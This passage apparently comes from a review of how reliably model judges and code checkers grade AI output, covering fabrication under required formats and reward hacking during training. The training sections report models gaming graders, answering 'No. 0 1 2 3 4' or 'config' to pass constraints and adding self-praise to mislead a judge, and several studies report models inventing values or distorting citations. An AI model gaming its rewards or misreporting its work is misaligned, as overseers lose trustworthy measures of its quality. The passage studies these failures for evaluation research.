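Then the researchers deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". These are the faults that the judges caught among those 24:

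| Judge | Texts alone | Texts and record ("in force") | Record headed "unverified note" | Record with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The judges still had both texts in the second column, so the one extra line made Gemini 3.1 Pro catch 22 fewer faulty answers. It passed all 23 that it missed without objection. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help much, as Gemini still caught only six. When the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements, every judge again caught fewer faults with the record than without it.

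A warning about gaps in the record restored most of Gemini's and GPT-5.5's catches, but also their false alarms. To test for false alarms, the researchers included 48 correct answers citing a document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. From the texts alone, Gemini wrongly objected to six and GPT-5.5 to eight. With the record, neither objected to any, and with the warning added, they again objected to six and eight. The judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts. Ideally, they would have weighed one against the other.

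When the researchers gave the judges a way to report that the record conflicted with the texts, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faults, so it had evidently detected many of the conflicts it had not reported earlier. The other three judges used it on at most three faults each.

Keeping the two checks separate would probably be better. A program could look up the citation in the damaged record while a judge checks only the texts, and either could flag the answer. Shah and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but their figures suggest that it would catch 47 of the 48 faults with Gemini, compared with 25 when Gemini sees the record and texts together. With Gemma, it would catch 37 compared with 23. The drawback would be the false alarms that each judge raises from the texts alone, six in 48 for both.

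The experiment covers one tidy collection of technical documents, and most of the replaced documents had nearly the same title as their successors, which made them easier to spot. Still, it identifies a problem that matters for any reference, because what an omission means depends on the question. A newsletter item that gives a cost is unfaithful to an engineer's survey that doesn't mention one, but a document missing from a record of replacements may still be out of date. A developer who supplies a reference should tell the judge how complete it is and test the judge on cases that the reference leaves out.

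Extra context can also make a judge fail correct work. *Grounded but Not Immune* gives an example in which a judge with access to a database confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly. It still failed the work because a false note attributed to an expert called the work faulty.

### Flaws that the judge made up

Judges invent details too. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found reports of judges that misdescribed a response, made up flaws in it or changed the task. In one test based on the design of clinical trials, a judge built on GPT-4o was supposed to grade answers to matching problems, but it altered the problems instead of grading answers to the original ones. Such inventions go further than adding a requirement to a rubric, because the judge is wrong about the text it was given.

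A flaw the judge made up can be hard to detect from a score, particularly if the response really is bad, because the judge still reaches the right verdict and a comparison with human labels counts it as a success. In an early version of the citations test, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation, without either document's text. It objected to all 24 faulty answers, which would have been a perfect score if every objection counted as a catch, but it gave the right reason for only 11.

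Scoring the judge by the reasons it gives also matters when answers are sound. In the main test, Gemini raised some objection to 22 of the 48 answers that cited the current document, although it never called that document out of date. The question used the old document's title, which may have caused some of these objections. But a developer who counted every objection would conclude that Gemini wrongly rejects nearly half of sound answers as outdated.

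A judge's explanation for its verdict may not be what led to it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes prefer eloquent but less accurate answers and then justify the choice by praising the writing. In the hard set of 245 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanation supported its verdict in only 44% of the correct choices checked, but so few were checked that the true figure could be anywhere from 11% to 78%.

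A simple safeguard is to make the judge quote the words it objects to and have a program confirm that they appear in the response. This would catch a judge that misdescribes the response, but not one that quotes a true statement and makes up a reason why it is false. When the source is available, the judge can also cite the passage that contradicts the claim. In the Eval-Pair Matrix experiment, 94% to 98.5% of the passages the judges cited were among those the researchers had altered.

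### Errors that models make on their own

A judge may catch a different share of planted errors than of the errors models make unprompted, partly because its catch rate depends on the mix of errors. Most of the errors planted in the Korean responses were changes to single words, and GPT-4o found 17% of all the planted errors. Based on its rates for each type, it would have found about 30% if word, sentence and paragraph errors had been equally common. Nobody knows which mix best represents the errors models make on their own, and it probably varies by task.

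The catch rate also depends on which model writes the errors. In the *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* study, judges scored up to 40 points lower on errors written by Claude than on those written by GPT-4o, though the two sets were rated similarly subtle. It also depends on which errors researchers keep. Son and colleagues dropped 34 of their 88 corrupted responses because reviewers couldn't identify the errors, but automated checks are most needed for the invented details that people overlook.

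We can also learn little from planted errors about misconceptions that the judge shares with the writer, because whoever plants an error already knows the correct answer. Selvam and Ghosh found no sign that judges overlook their own model's errors, but those errors came from altered passages, and the judges could check them against the originals. Their result is weak evidence about cases where there is no source and both models have learned the same mistake.

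Errors that a model makes on its own could also be easier to catch in some cases, for example when a confused model contradicts itself several times. Developers therefore can't use the catch rate on planted errors to correct a judge's results on real responses. Suppose a judge flags 3% of a model's claims as false, and all of those flags are right. The true error rate is about 3.6% if the judge catches 83% of the false claims, but 10% if it catches only 30%. To find out which is closer, people have to check a sample of the real responses, including claims that the judge passed.

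## Experiments with required formats that leave no honest answer

Some formats force a model to choose between inventing a detail and breaking the format. Suppose a school uses a model to turn parents' phone messages into attendance records, and its software expects three fields:

```
reason: "illness", "medical appointment" or "family event"
return_date: a date
message: text
```

A parent says, "Sam won't be in today," and hangs up. If the model enters "illness" and tomorrow's date, a code checker passes the record because every field has a value of the right type. If the model replies that the parent gave no reason, the checker fails it. The flaw is that the format requires information the parent didn't give. The tenants' request for a quotation that wasn't in the notice had the same flaw, and so does a form that requires three complaints from a customer who made one.

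Planted errors test whether a judge notices invented details. To test whether a format causes those inventions, researchers can change only the answer format while keeping the question the same.

### The same question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, ran this experiment on thirteen models. The main inputs were 40 social media posts that showed the number of likes and replies but not the text of any reply. One post had 12,400 likes and 870 replies. The models had to describe how people were reacting, in one of three formats:

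- two to four sentences of prose
- JSON in which the model could decline to fill in any field, by entering "insufficient_evidence" or null (an empty value)
- JSON with required fields and no way to decline: a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation

The JSON is easy to grade because the replies are missing, which makes any description of them unsupported. A program only has to check whether each field contains a concrete value or one of the permitted ways to decline. If the replies were present, a grader would have to read them to decide whether "mixed" was correct. The prose still needed a judge, which agreed with a second judge 93% of the time (kappa 0.61), so the prose results are less certain.

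These are the percentages of trials in which each model invented a reaction:

| Model | Prose | JSON with a way to decline | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Nine open models (average) | 91 | 94 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 trials when it could write prose, but did so every time it had to fill in the fields. It reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen.

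Ten of the thirteen models invented a reaction in 100% of trials with required fields, but that figure overstates the effect of the format. Nine of those ten are the open models, which had already invented a reaction in 65% to 100% of prose trials. Required fields raised their average by only nine points. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 55% to zero because it ignored the form in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. Claude Opus 4.8 did the same in 39 of 53 trials.

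When given the option to decline, GPT-5.5 used it every time, but eight of the nine open models still invented a reaction in at least 92% of trials. The ninth, Gemma 4 26B, did so in 60%.

Usman also tested five open models with constrained decoding, which blocks any output that doesn't fit the schema (the definition of the required fields). When the schema gave the models no way to decline, they invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of trials. This was practically inevitable, since the software permitted only concrete sentiments. The other version is more informative because its schema let the models decline. In 200 trials, they never declined to fill in the sentiment, the themes or the quotation. They declined 12 times to fill in a fourth field, on how controversial the post was.

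Usman concludes that these models decline only when declining has no downside. A simpler explanation is that they treat a large number of likes as enough evidence to describe a reaction, as they mostly did in prose.

Prompt instructions don't reliably solve the problem either. When fields were required, telling the models not to infer sentiment made no difference for four of the six tested, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4 went from 100% to zero by entering null everywhere. This part had only ten trials per model.

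### Why closed lists drew more inventions

The second set of inputs was 20 customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. As before, GPT-5.5 invented nothing when it wrote prose or could decline, but invented something in every trial with required fields. It made up the customer's sentiment in all 20 of those trials, complaints in three and a quotation in none.

A model can answer honestly in a text field, as GPT-5.5 did when it wrote "no quote available", but it can answer honestly from a closed list only if the list includes a suitable value. On the school's form, a model could write in the message field that the parent gave no reason, but it would still have to choose "illness" or one of the other two reasons.

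The fields also differ in how easy they are to guess. Given a ticket with high priority and three earlier contacts, GPT-5.5 reported that the customer was "frustrated". Those details make frustration plausible, but nothing in the ticket suggests the customer's exact words. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask for the sentiment once from a closed list and once as free text. Without that test, the best evidence for the first explanation is that GPT-5.5 always declined when the form allowed it, so the ticket's details alone were not enough to cause a guess.

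The example also qualifies the claim that the scoring needs no judge. The program applies its rule consistently, but Usman decided in advance that likes and earlier contacts are not evidence of sentiment. Some readers would reasonably take 12,400 likes as a sign of approval, though the invented themes and quotations are much harder to defend.

None of the Claude models invented anything about the tickets. Haiku and Sonnet refused to use the required format in all 20 trials, although Sonnet had invented a reaction to 90% of the posts. Opus often returned JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. A program can read that more easily than a prose apology, but it still isn't in the format the software requires.

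The samples are small, so a result of 40 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of 91%, and 20 out of 20 with 84%. The inputs are of only two kinds, both made from templates, and Sonnet's behaviour shows that a result for one kind may not apply to the other. Usman also reached the commercial models through coding tools, whose hidden instructions could have affected the results in either direction.

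Newer models may do better. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests whether agents make false claims under pressure. GPT-6 Astra made few such claims and Claude Opus 5 made none in the cases with a clear verdict. But reporting on a task differs from filling in a form, so this is only weak evidence about required fields.

### Real papers in the wrong journals

A model can also meet a constraint by altering something true. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which had no search tools, for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. Computer scientists publish much of their best-known work at conferences instead of in journals. The prompt required a journal, volume, issue and page numbers for every article, and allowed no blank fields or explanations.

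Students looked up all 250 records from each configuration, and Niimi sorted the errors into three groups:

- **Constraint violation:** the paper exists, but it is a conference paper or preprint and the model presents it as one.
- **Distortion:** the paper exists, but the model has changed its details to make it look like a journal article. For example, a model moved a paper from the NeurIPS conference to an IEEE journal and made up the volume and page numbers.
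- **Fabrication:** no such paper exists.

The last row of this table follows by subtraction:

| Share of records | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Distortion | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Fabrication | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Real journal article | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

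(The study's main table gives 8.8% for GPT-5.2's fabrications without reasoning, but the count is 20 out of 250.)

Most of the violations that disappeared with reasoning were replaced by real journal articles, as the user had asked, although some of those records contain smaller errors. The share of real articles rose by 53 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 28 for Gemini. The share of distorted and fabricated records rose less, from 12.8% to 21.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 12.8% to 24.8% for Gemini. Niimi concludes that reasoning models trade honest violations for distortions that are harder to detect, but this describes only a minority of the violations that disappeared. The rise in GPT-5.2's outright fabrications, from 20 to 27, could easily be chance.

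The high share of real journal articles also shows that this request was often possible to fulfill, though difficult, whereas in PhantomFill no concrete answer could be right. The form also gave the models a limited way to be honest by asking how confident they were, from 0 to 100, that each paper existed exactly as described. The three error groups don't account for these ratings, so a distorted record counts the same whether the model was 20% or 95% confident in it.

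A checker that only looks for filled fields passes both distortions and fabrications. One that searches for the title catches the fabrications but passes the distortions, because it finds a real paper. To catch those too, it has to compare the journal and page numbers.

### No inventions in 5,760 answers

Eliav's July 2026 experiments, which also tested long lists of rules, seem to show the opposite. Five models read descriptions of fictional solar systems, guilds and creatures, then answered questions about facts missing from the descriptions. None of the 5,760 answers contained an invented fact.

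Eliav wrote 20 questions for each of six text lengths, so there were about 120 different questions, far fewer than 5,760. Eliav asked each one three times in four layouts. If the questions are a fair sample, up to 2.5% of similar questions could still lead a model to invent something. The rates in PhantomFill are far higher, so the design of the experiments must explain most of the difference.

One difference is that Eliav varied the layout of the source, such as prose or tables, but never required the model to fill in a field. A model could say that the information was missing, and the scoring counted this as correct. GPT-5.5's results show how much this option can matter.

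The answer format can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Haiku 4.5 took part in both studies. It invented nothing about the fictional worlds but described unseen reactions in 55% of Usman's prose trials. Differences between the questions probably explain much of this gap. A model has little basis for guessing the name of a guild's founder if the text never gives it, but it can more easily guess how people reacted to a post with thousands of likes. A request to sum up a mood also sounds less like a demand for a specific fact. The prompts differed too, and Eliav's may have encouraged caution, since some models replied with the exact phrase "insufficient information".

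A model could also score perfectly on absent facts by refusing every question, as Eliav points out. Some models did refuse much more often when the text was long. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku refused to answer 90% of questions that contained a false statement. At 2,000 tokens, it refused none of them, and all five models answered nearly every ordinary question correctly. Blanket refusal therefore can't explain why the models didn't invent facts when the text was short.

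The result is good evidence that models can recognise a missing fact when someone asks for it plainly, but it doesn't show what they would do with a required field. A useful follow-up would put the same 120 questions into forms, some with text fields and some with closed lists.

### Grading requests that can't be met honestly

A grader should decide whether a request can be met before reading the response, as *AgentHabit* (2026) recommends. Otherwise, a plausible invention may make an impossible request look possible. *SEIF* (2026) treats constraints as conflicting only if no output could satisfy them all, so a difficult request doesn't count as impossible. Constraints do conflict, for example, when a required item isn't in the source and the model may not use outside knowledge.

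*AgentHabit* sorts responses to impossible requests into four groups: explaining the problem, explaining it and offering an alternative, quietly changing the request, and pretending to have met it. *ConInstruct* (2025) has a separate category for asking the user to clarify. These distinctions are useful because models often don't mention the problem. In *VCIFBench* (2026), which gave models contradictory instructions about videos, only 60 of 1,000 responses said that the requirements couldn't all be met.

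For a form, the fairest test includes an allowed way to decline. Suppose the school adds "not stated" to its list of reasons and tries four models on 1,000 messages, of which 50 give no reason. The numbers are invented, and all the other answers are correct:

| Model's behaviour | Valid format | Inventions (50 messages) | Honest format breaks (50 messages) | Needless "not stated" (950 messages) |
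|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters "illness" when there is no reason | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Replies in prose when there is no reason | 95% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Enters "not stated" when there is no reason, and for 38 other messages | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Always enters "not stated" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A format checker ranks the second model last, even though that model never gives the school false information. Scoring honest format breaks separately corrects this while still counting them as faults. If the school needs a single score, then when the reason is missing, a valid "not stated" should earn the most, an honest format break less and an invention the least. Some benchmarks similarly reward abstaining.

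The last column requires control cases in which the evidence is present. Without them, the fourth model would look perfect. In Usman's controls, where the tickets came with a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly. Controls also let the grader count missing information separately from made-up information. *ExtractBench* (2026) records an omission when the model leaves out a value that the source contains, and a hallucination when it supplies one that the source lacks.

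*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding "Unknown" to answerable true-or-false questions lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Random, unrelated words, used as a control, had a similar effect, so many of the models' "Unknown" answers probably didn't reflect real doubt.

*VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) posed unanswerable questions about images, such as what a mechanical horse eats. LLaVA, a small open model, almost never abstained when it had four answer options, but abstained at least 95% of the time when it had none. Without options, it also abstained on 97% of answerable questions, probably because the prompt still asked for an option number and the only number it mentioned was 5, the code for abstaining.

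A format that lets models decline also has to make that option clear. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from multiple-choice maths questions and let models abstain. Even when warned that there might be no valid option, nine models chose a wrong answer in 10% to 52% of cases. Lack of knowledge explains only part of this, because the models often chose wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly every time before the correct option was removed.

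On those questions, the wording of the instruction mattered much more than the penalty. Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong answer 31% of the time when the prompt stated only the scoring rule, and 9% when the prompt also said to abstain if no option was valid. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points changed no model's rate by more than 1.5 percentage points. A correct answer earned four points, so even with the two-point penalty, a model should still have guessed if it was more than a third sure. A larger penalty might have had more effect, but a clear instruction is the obvious thing to try first.

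### What the software needs

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, describes a feature that makes responses follow a schema, so that programs don't have to check the format or ask again. Every field must be present, and OpenAI warns that this can lead to hallucinations if the input has nothing to do with the schema. The separate field for refusals is for safety, not for missing evidence.

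A valid format is weak evidence that the contents are correct. In *SO-Bench* (2025), an Apple benchmark in which models extract data from images, GPT-5 followed the schema 95% of the time with OpenAI's schema feature, but only 63% of its field values matched the reference. With an ordinary prompt, the figures were 99.7% and 65%. The gap is too large to ignore, even though some of the mismatches may be acceptable alternatives.

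If a program can't handle a response in prose, an honest refusal may stop it from working, but someone is likely to notice. A false value can go straight into the records and may be hard to correct later. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a user asked a model to add a company's stock to a watchlist without naming the company. The model guessed Apple and added it. When the user then named Zeta, the model added it but left Apple on the list.

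A school with 50 unexplained absences a day can't accept either crashes or false records. The best solution is usually to make the format accept an honest answer. In the PhantomFill results, only GPT-5.5 with a way to decline completely avoided both inventing values and breaking the format. OpenAI's feature allows a required field to be null, so adding an honest option often takes only a small change to the schema, although the software that reads the record must also accept null.

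Filling the gap with an ordinary value is riskier. *SO-Bench* instructs models never to hallucinate, but also to fill required fields with placeholders when they can't read the answer. The placeholder is "#" for text and 1 January 1970 for dates, and both look suspicious enough to catch. For a closed list without a default, the placeholder is the first value. In the school's original form that would be "illness", which looks the same as a real answer. The benchmark's reference answers follow the same rule, so its grader would mark "illness" as correct.

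A schema can also accept either a completed record or a short object that explains why the model can't complete it, much like the one Opus devised. OpenAI's feature supports such alternatives inside a larger object. It also produces fields in the order the schema lists them, so the school could put a field for whether the parent gave a reason before the field for the reason itself. That order might reduce invented details, but a developer would have to test it.

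Many open models will probably keep inventing answers even when they can decline. For those models, it is safer to have a program check that the evidence exists before calling the model. If a support ticket has no transcript, the program can enter "not available" itself instead of asking the model what the customer said.

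## Training experiments with graders as the reward

Developers also use graders to train models, by rewarding the responses that score well. This tests a grader more severely than scoring a fixed set of responses does. In a fixed set, a flaw that the grader misses affects the scores only if some response happens to have it. During training, responses with that flaw earn more reward, so the model learns to write more of them.

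In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several responses to the same prompt and a program scores each one by a fixed rule. Training then adjusts the model to make responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Suppose a prompt asks how to descale a kettle and requires exactly three numbers. The model writes eight responses. Seven are sensible explanations with too many or too few numbers, and they score 0. The eighth is "1, 2, 3." and scores 1, so training makes that kind of response more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward goes up but the quality it was meant to measure doesn't.

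Judges can have the same problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of real quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Over many responses the noise mostly cancels out, but a bias towards long answers consistently raises their scores.

### An early trade-off with faithfulness

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, found that training a model to follow instructions could make it less faithful. They used ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, so no grader supplied a reward. They first trained LLaMA-7B, a small 2023 model, to answer questions and write summaries from supplied passages, then trained it on general instructions with good responses.

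The second stage raised the model's instruction-following score, as rated by GPT-4, from 0.30 to 0.74. On abstractive tasks, where the model writes a summary or answer in its own words, faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.55. A smaller model measured faithfulness by estimating whether the passage implied each sentence of the output. Faithfulness fell much less when the model only had to copy a phrase from the passage.

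The second stage also made the responses longer, which gave them more room for unsupported statements. To check whether this explained the drop in faithfulness, Wu and colleagues looked separately at responses no longer than the reference answer and at those more than 100 tokens longer. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, but more among the longer responses, so length explains only part of the drop.

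In the reverse experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a chat model on tasks with supplied passages, and its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. They conclude that the two goals conflict, but forgetting could explain much of both results. They had removed tasks with a supplied source from the instruction data, and models often lose skills that later training doesn't exercise. A control model trained on something unrelated, such as arithmetic, would have helped separate the two explanations.

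The trade-off was also partly avoidable. Wu and colleagues trained a model on both kinds of data, had it write new responses, and trained it further on 8,000 of those that automatic graders rated highly. The further training improved faithfulness by up to 18.8% compared with mixing the data alone, without lowering the instruction-following score.

Newer results also suggest that the goals are compatible. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach small models to answer when a passage contained the answer and to say "I don't know" when it didn't. When the models were trained on both kinds of passage for each question, IFEval scores rose slightly for all three models tested, for example from 76.9 to 77.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. But IFEval checks things like word counts and formats, whereas the 2024 study used GPT-4 to rate open-ended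 answers.

Most models still answer too readily. Zhang and colleagues report that 35 of 39 models were more likely to answer when they lacked evidence than to abstain when they had it, though the paper's averages show 34. They suggest that RLVR may contribute, because it often gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, but they didn't test this. Safety data may matter too. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that removing it from a model's training made the model more faithful overall, with most of the gain on safety-related material.

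### Code checkers as the reward

Alongside IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues released a training method that uses RLVR with code checkers. They took requests from a public dataset and attached up to six constraints to each, drawn from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones that aren't in IFBench. They kept a list of constraints that contradict each other to avoid impossible combinations. The reward is a weighted sum over the constraints, so a response can earn credit for meeting only some of them.

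Training with graders as the reward raised the IFEval score of an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. On IFBench's constraints about individual words, the score rose from 7.0 to 48.1. Training with five or six constraints per request worked better than training with three or fewer, even though neither benchmark has more than three per request.

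The team also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two existing responses. With the same prompts and checkers, DPO scored 79.7 on IFEval, compared with 89.7 for reinforcement learning. The scores were closer on IFBench, at 29.3 for DPO and 30.6 for reinforcement learning, which means much of reinforcement learning's advantage was on constraint types the models had trained on.

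The training that produced these gains also lowered the Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark graded by a judge, from 33.5 to 21.3. When GPT-4.1 rated the model's answers to the IFEval and IFBench requests without considering the constraints, it gave higher ratings to the answers from before training. The maths answer that only repeated the required keywords came from this kind of training.

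As a remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues added a general reward model to the code checks. If a response met at least one constraint, they added one point when the reward model scored it above 7, which is about average, and subtracted half a point when the score was lower. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, but IFBench reached only 30, which kept about a quarter of the original gain. The model trained with this combined reward may have trained for less time, which could explain some of the difference.

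Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, measured shortcuts with trap prompts. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>", and a program checks whether the model copies the placeholder instead of writing a title. When code alone determined the reward, a small Qwen model took such shortcuts on up to 65.74% of the traps. Guo and colleagues then added a judge that checks only whether the response does what the user wanted, and rewarded only responses that also passed this check. They report that it reduced the rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. The model never trains on the traps, so it can't learn to avoid them, but the traps catch only shortcuts that the researchers anticipated.

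### Five numbers instead of an answer

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied these side effects in more detail. They used code to check whether each IFBench response met its constraints, and had judges rate from 1 to 10 how well it answered the request, ignoring the constraints. Among leading models, those with higher constraint scores tended to get lower ratings. All the models they compared did well when given the requests without constraints, so they were clearly able to answer them.

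In the most striking case, DeepSeek V4 Pro's explanation scored 9.33 when the prompt contained only the request. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and scored 2.00. IFBench gives that reply full marks. Artificial Analysis ranks models on IFBench by constraint scores alone, so the problem wouldn't show up in its ranking.

Comparing finished models can't show that training caused the pattern. The OLMo 3 family of open models gives better evidence because its developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version met more constraints but answered the requests less well. However, that training stage also included other tasks.

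Yoon and colleagues ran the IFBench training method in five settings: two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without reasoning, and an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93, but quality fell in all five settings, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

Learning to meet difficult constraints explains only part of the drop in quality. Quality fell by 2.05 points when a model went from failing a prompt's constraints to passing them, but also by 1.26 points when it passed both before and after training. In one example, the user asked what a Python function does and required that the response use no word more than five times. Before training, the model's explanation passed and earned 7 for quality. After training, the model answered "config", which also passed.

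Constraints on individual words, the hardest type for these models, produced the largest gains in constraint satisfaction and the largest drops in quality. Responses also became much shorter. The kettle example suggests that this happens because the training software has few good responses to reward when nearly every real answer fails, so it rewards almost empty ones that pass.

The harm extended beyond IFBench. On three rubric-based benchmarks, the trained models beat their earlier versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons.

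### Keeping the answer likely

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what the code reward leaves out:

probability of a response, given the request and constraints ∝ probability that it meets the constraints × probability of the response, given the request alone

A code checker covers only the first factor. The response "1, 2, 3." scores well on that factor but very badly on the second, because hardly anyone would answer a question about a kettle that way.

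Adding a bonus that grows with the second probability is one fix, but it creates another shortcut. A model can raise the likelihood of its response by repeating itself, because repetitive text is easy to predict. With this bonus, Qwen3-1.7B's average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

Their method, CALIF, gives a bonus only for a likelihood within a certain range. Before training, the original model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The software calculates how likely each is, per token, given only the request. The first response sets the lower limit and the second sets the upper limit. During training, the reward is then:

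- below the lower limit, the share of constraints met
- between the limits, the share of constraints met plus a bonus of 0.1, if the response meets at least one
- above the upper limit, zero

The lower limit discourages responses that answer the request less well than the original model did, and the upper limit discourages repetition. With Qwen3-1.7B, both turned out to be necessary:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average length (tokens) |
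|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Code only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Code plus unlimited likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |

Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64, with quality at 4.59. Its gain was about 43% as large as the code reward's, but it avoided the loss of quality. On the rubric-based benchmarks, it beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons.

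A simpler way to protect quality is to penalise the model more heavily for moving away from its original behaviour. With Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to keep quality at 3.98 left constraint satisfaction at 23.00, barely above where it started. Using a judge for the bonus worked better. With the Tülu model, a stronger judge led to higher quality than CALIF (5.43 versus 5.23) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.89 versus 29.78). The judge had an advantage on quality because its grading prompt in training was the same one used in the final evaluation. CALIF needs less compute because it doesn't use a second model.

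### What human ratings would add

Model judges, rather than people, rated the quality of all these responses. GPT-5.6 Sol rated those in the training experiments, using a prompt that covers depth and creativity as well as accuracy. That prompt could favour fuller answers, as model judges often do anyway. People would surely agree that "config" is a useless explanation, so the large drop under the code reward is probably real. They are much less certain to notice the difference between 4.51 and 4.59.

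The judge also rated each response against the request without its constraint, so it couldn't tell a careless answer from the best one the constraint allowed. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice. Any such recipe will be worse than an ordinary one, but it might still please the person who asked for it. Human raters who saw the whole prompt could judge whether a response was good given the constraint. They could also say whether they would prefer a full answer that breaks the constraint or a less complete one that meets it.

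Ratings by people who checked the facts would be especially useful, because neither CALIF nor the code reward checks whether a response is true, and an invented detail can also be a very likely answer. In one example, about relativistic speed, the CALIF response scored 7 for quality, up from 5 before training, but it wrongly says that the formula for adding velocities describes time dilation.

### Rubric verdicts as the reward

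He et al., who built AdvancedIF, trained Llama 4 Maverick with another version of Maverick as the judge. The judge graded each response against a rubric from their rubric-writing model, and the response earned a reward only if it met every criterion.

They first trained the judge on verdicts by human experts, which raised its F1 against such verdicts from 0.515 to 0.728. OpenAI's o3-mini, the usual judge for AdvancedIF, scored 0.723. Because o3-mini also graded the final AdvancedIF test, the trained model couldn't score well merely by exploiting quirks of the judge it had trained with. The model's AdvancedIF score rose from 51.4 to 58.1. On MultiChallenge, which tests longer conversations, its score rose from 37.4 to 40.3, and on IFEval it barely changed, from 89.9 to 90.0.

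The team also tried rewarding the share of criteria met, which gave an AdvancedIF score of 53.6. The team reports 55.7 for an equal mix of this reward and the all-or-nothing reward, but the mix's three category scores average 52.8. All-or-nothing scoring was best overall, though the share of criteria met worked better for instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation (64.4 compared with 56.4).

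In early runs, the model learned to add self-praise such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving higher scores. To counter this, He et al. used the better-trained judge and added two criteria for every response. One requires the response to be free of odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires its last sentence to be complete. They say this fully solved the problem, but they support the claim with examples and don't give a measured rate.

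One of those examples shows errors that the rubric reward can still miss. A user asked for an invitation to a child's dragon-themed party that included the date, time and location, but didn't supply those details. The model trained with the better judge made up a date, a time, a street address and an email address. A rubric that only requires the invitation to include these details would reward the invented ones. The user also asked for only five exclamation marks, and the response has ten. He et al. present it as the better of two responses, and it is, because the other continues with repeated exclamation-mark counts and rewrites.

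*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured reward hacking in medicine and science. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on rewards from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then checked the criteria that each judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

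The stronger judge solved only part of the problem. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

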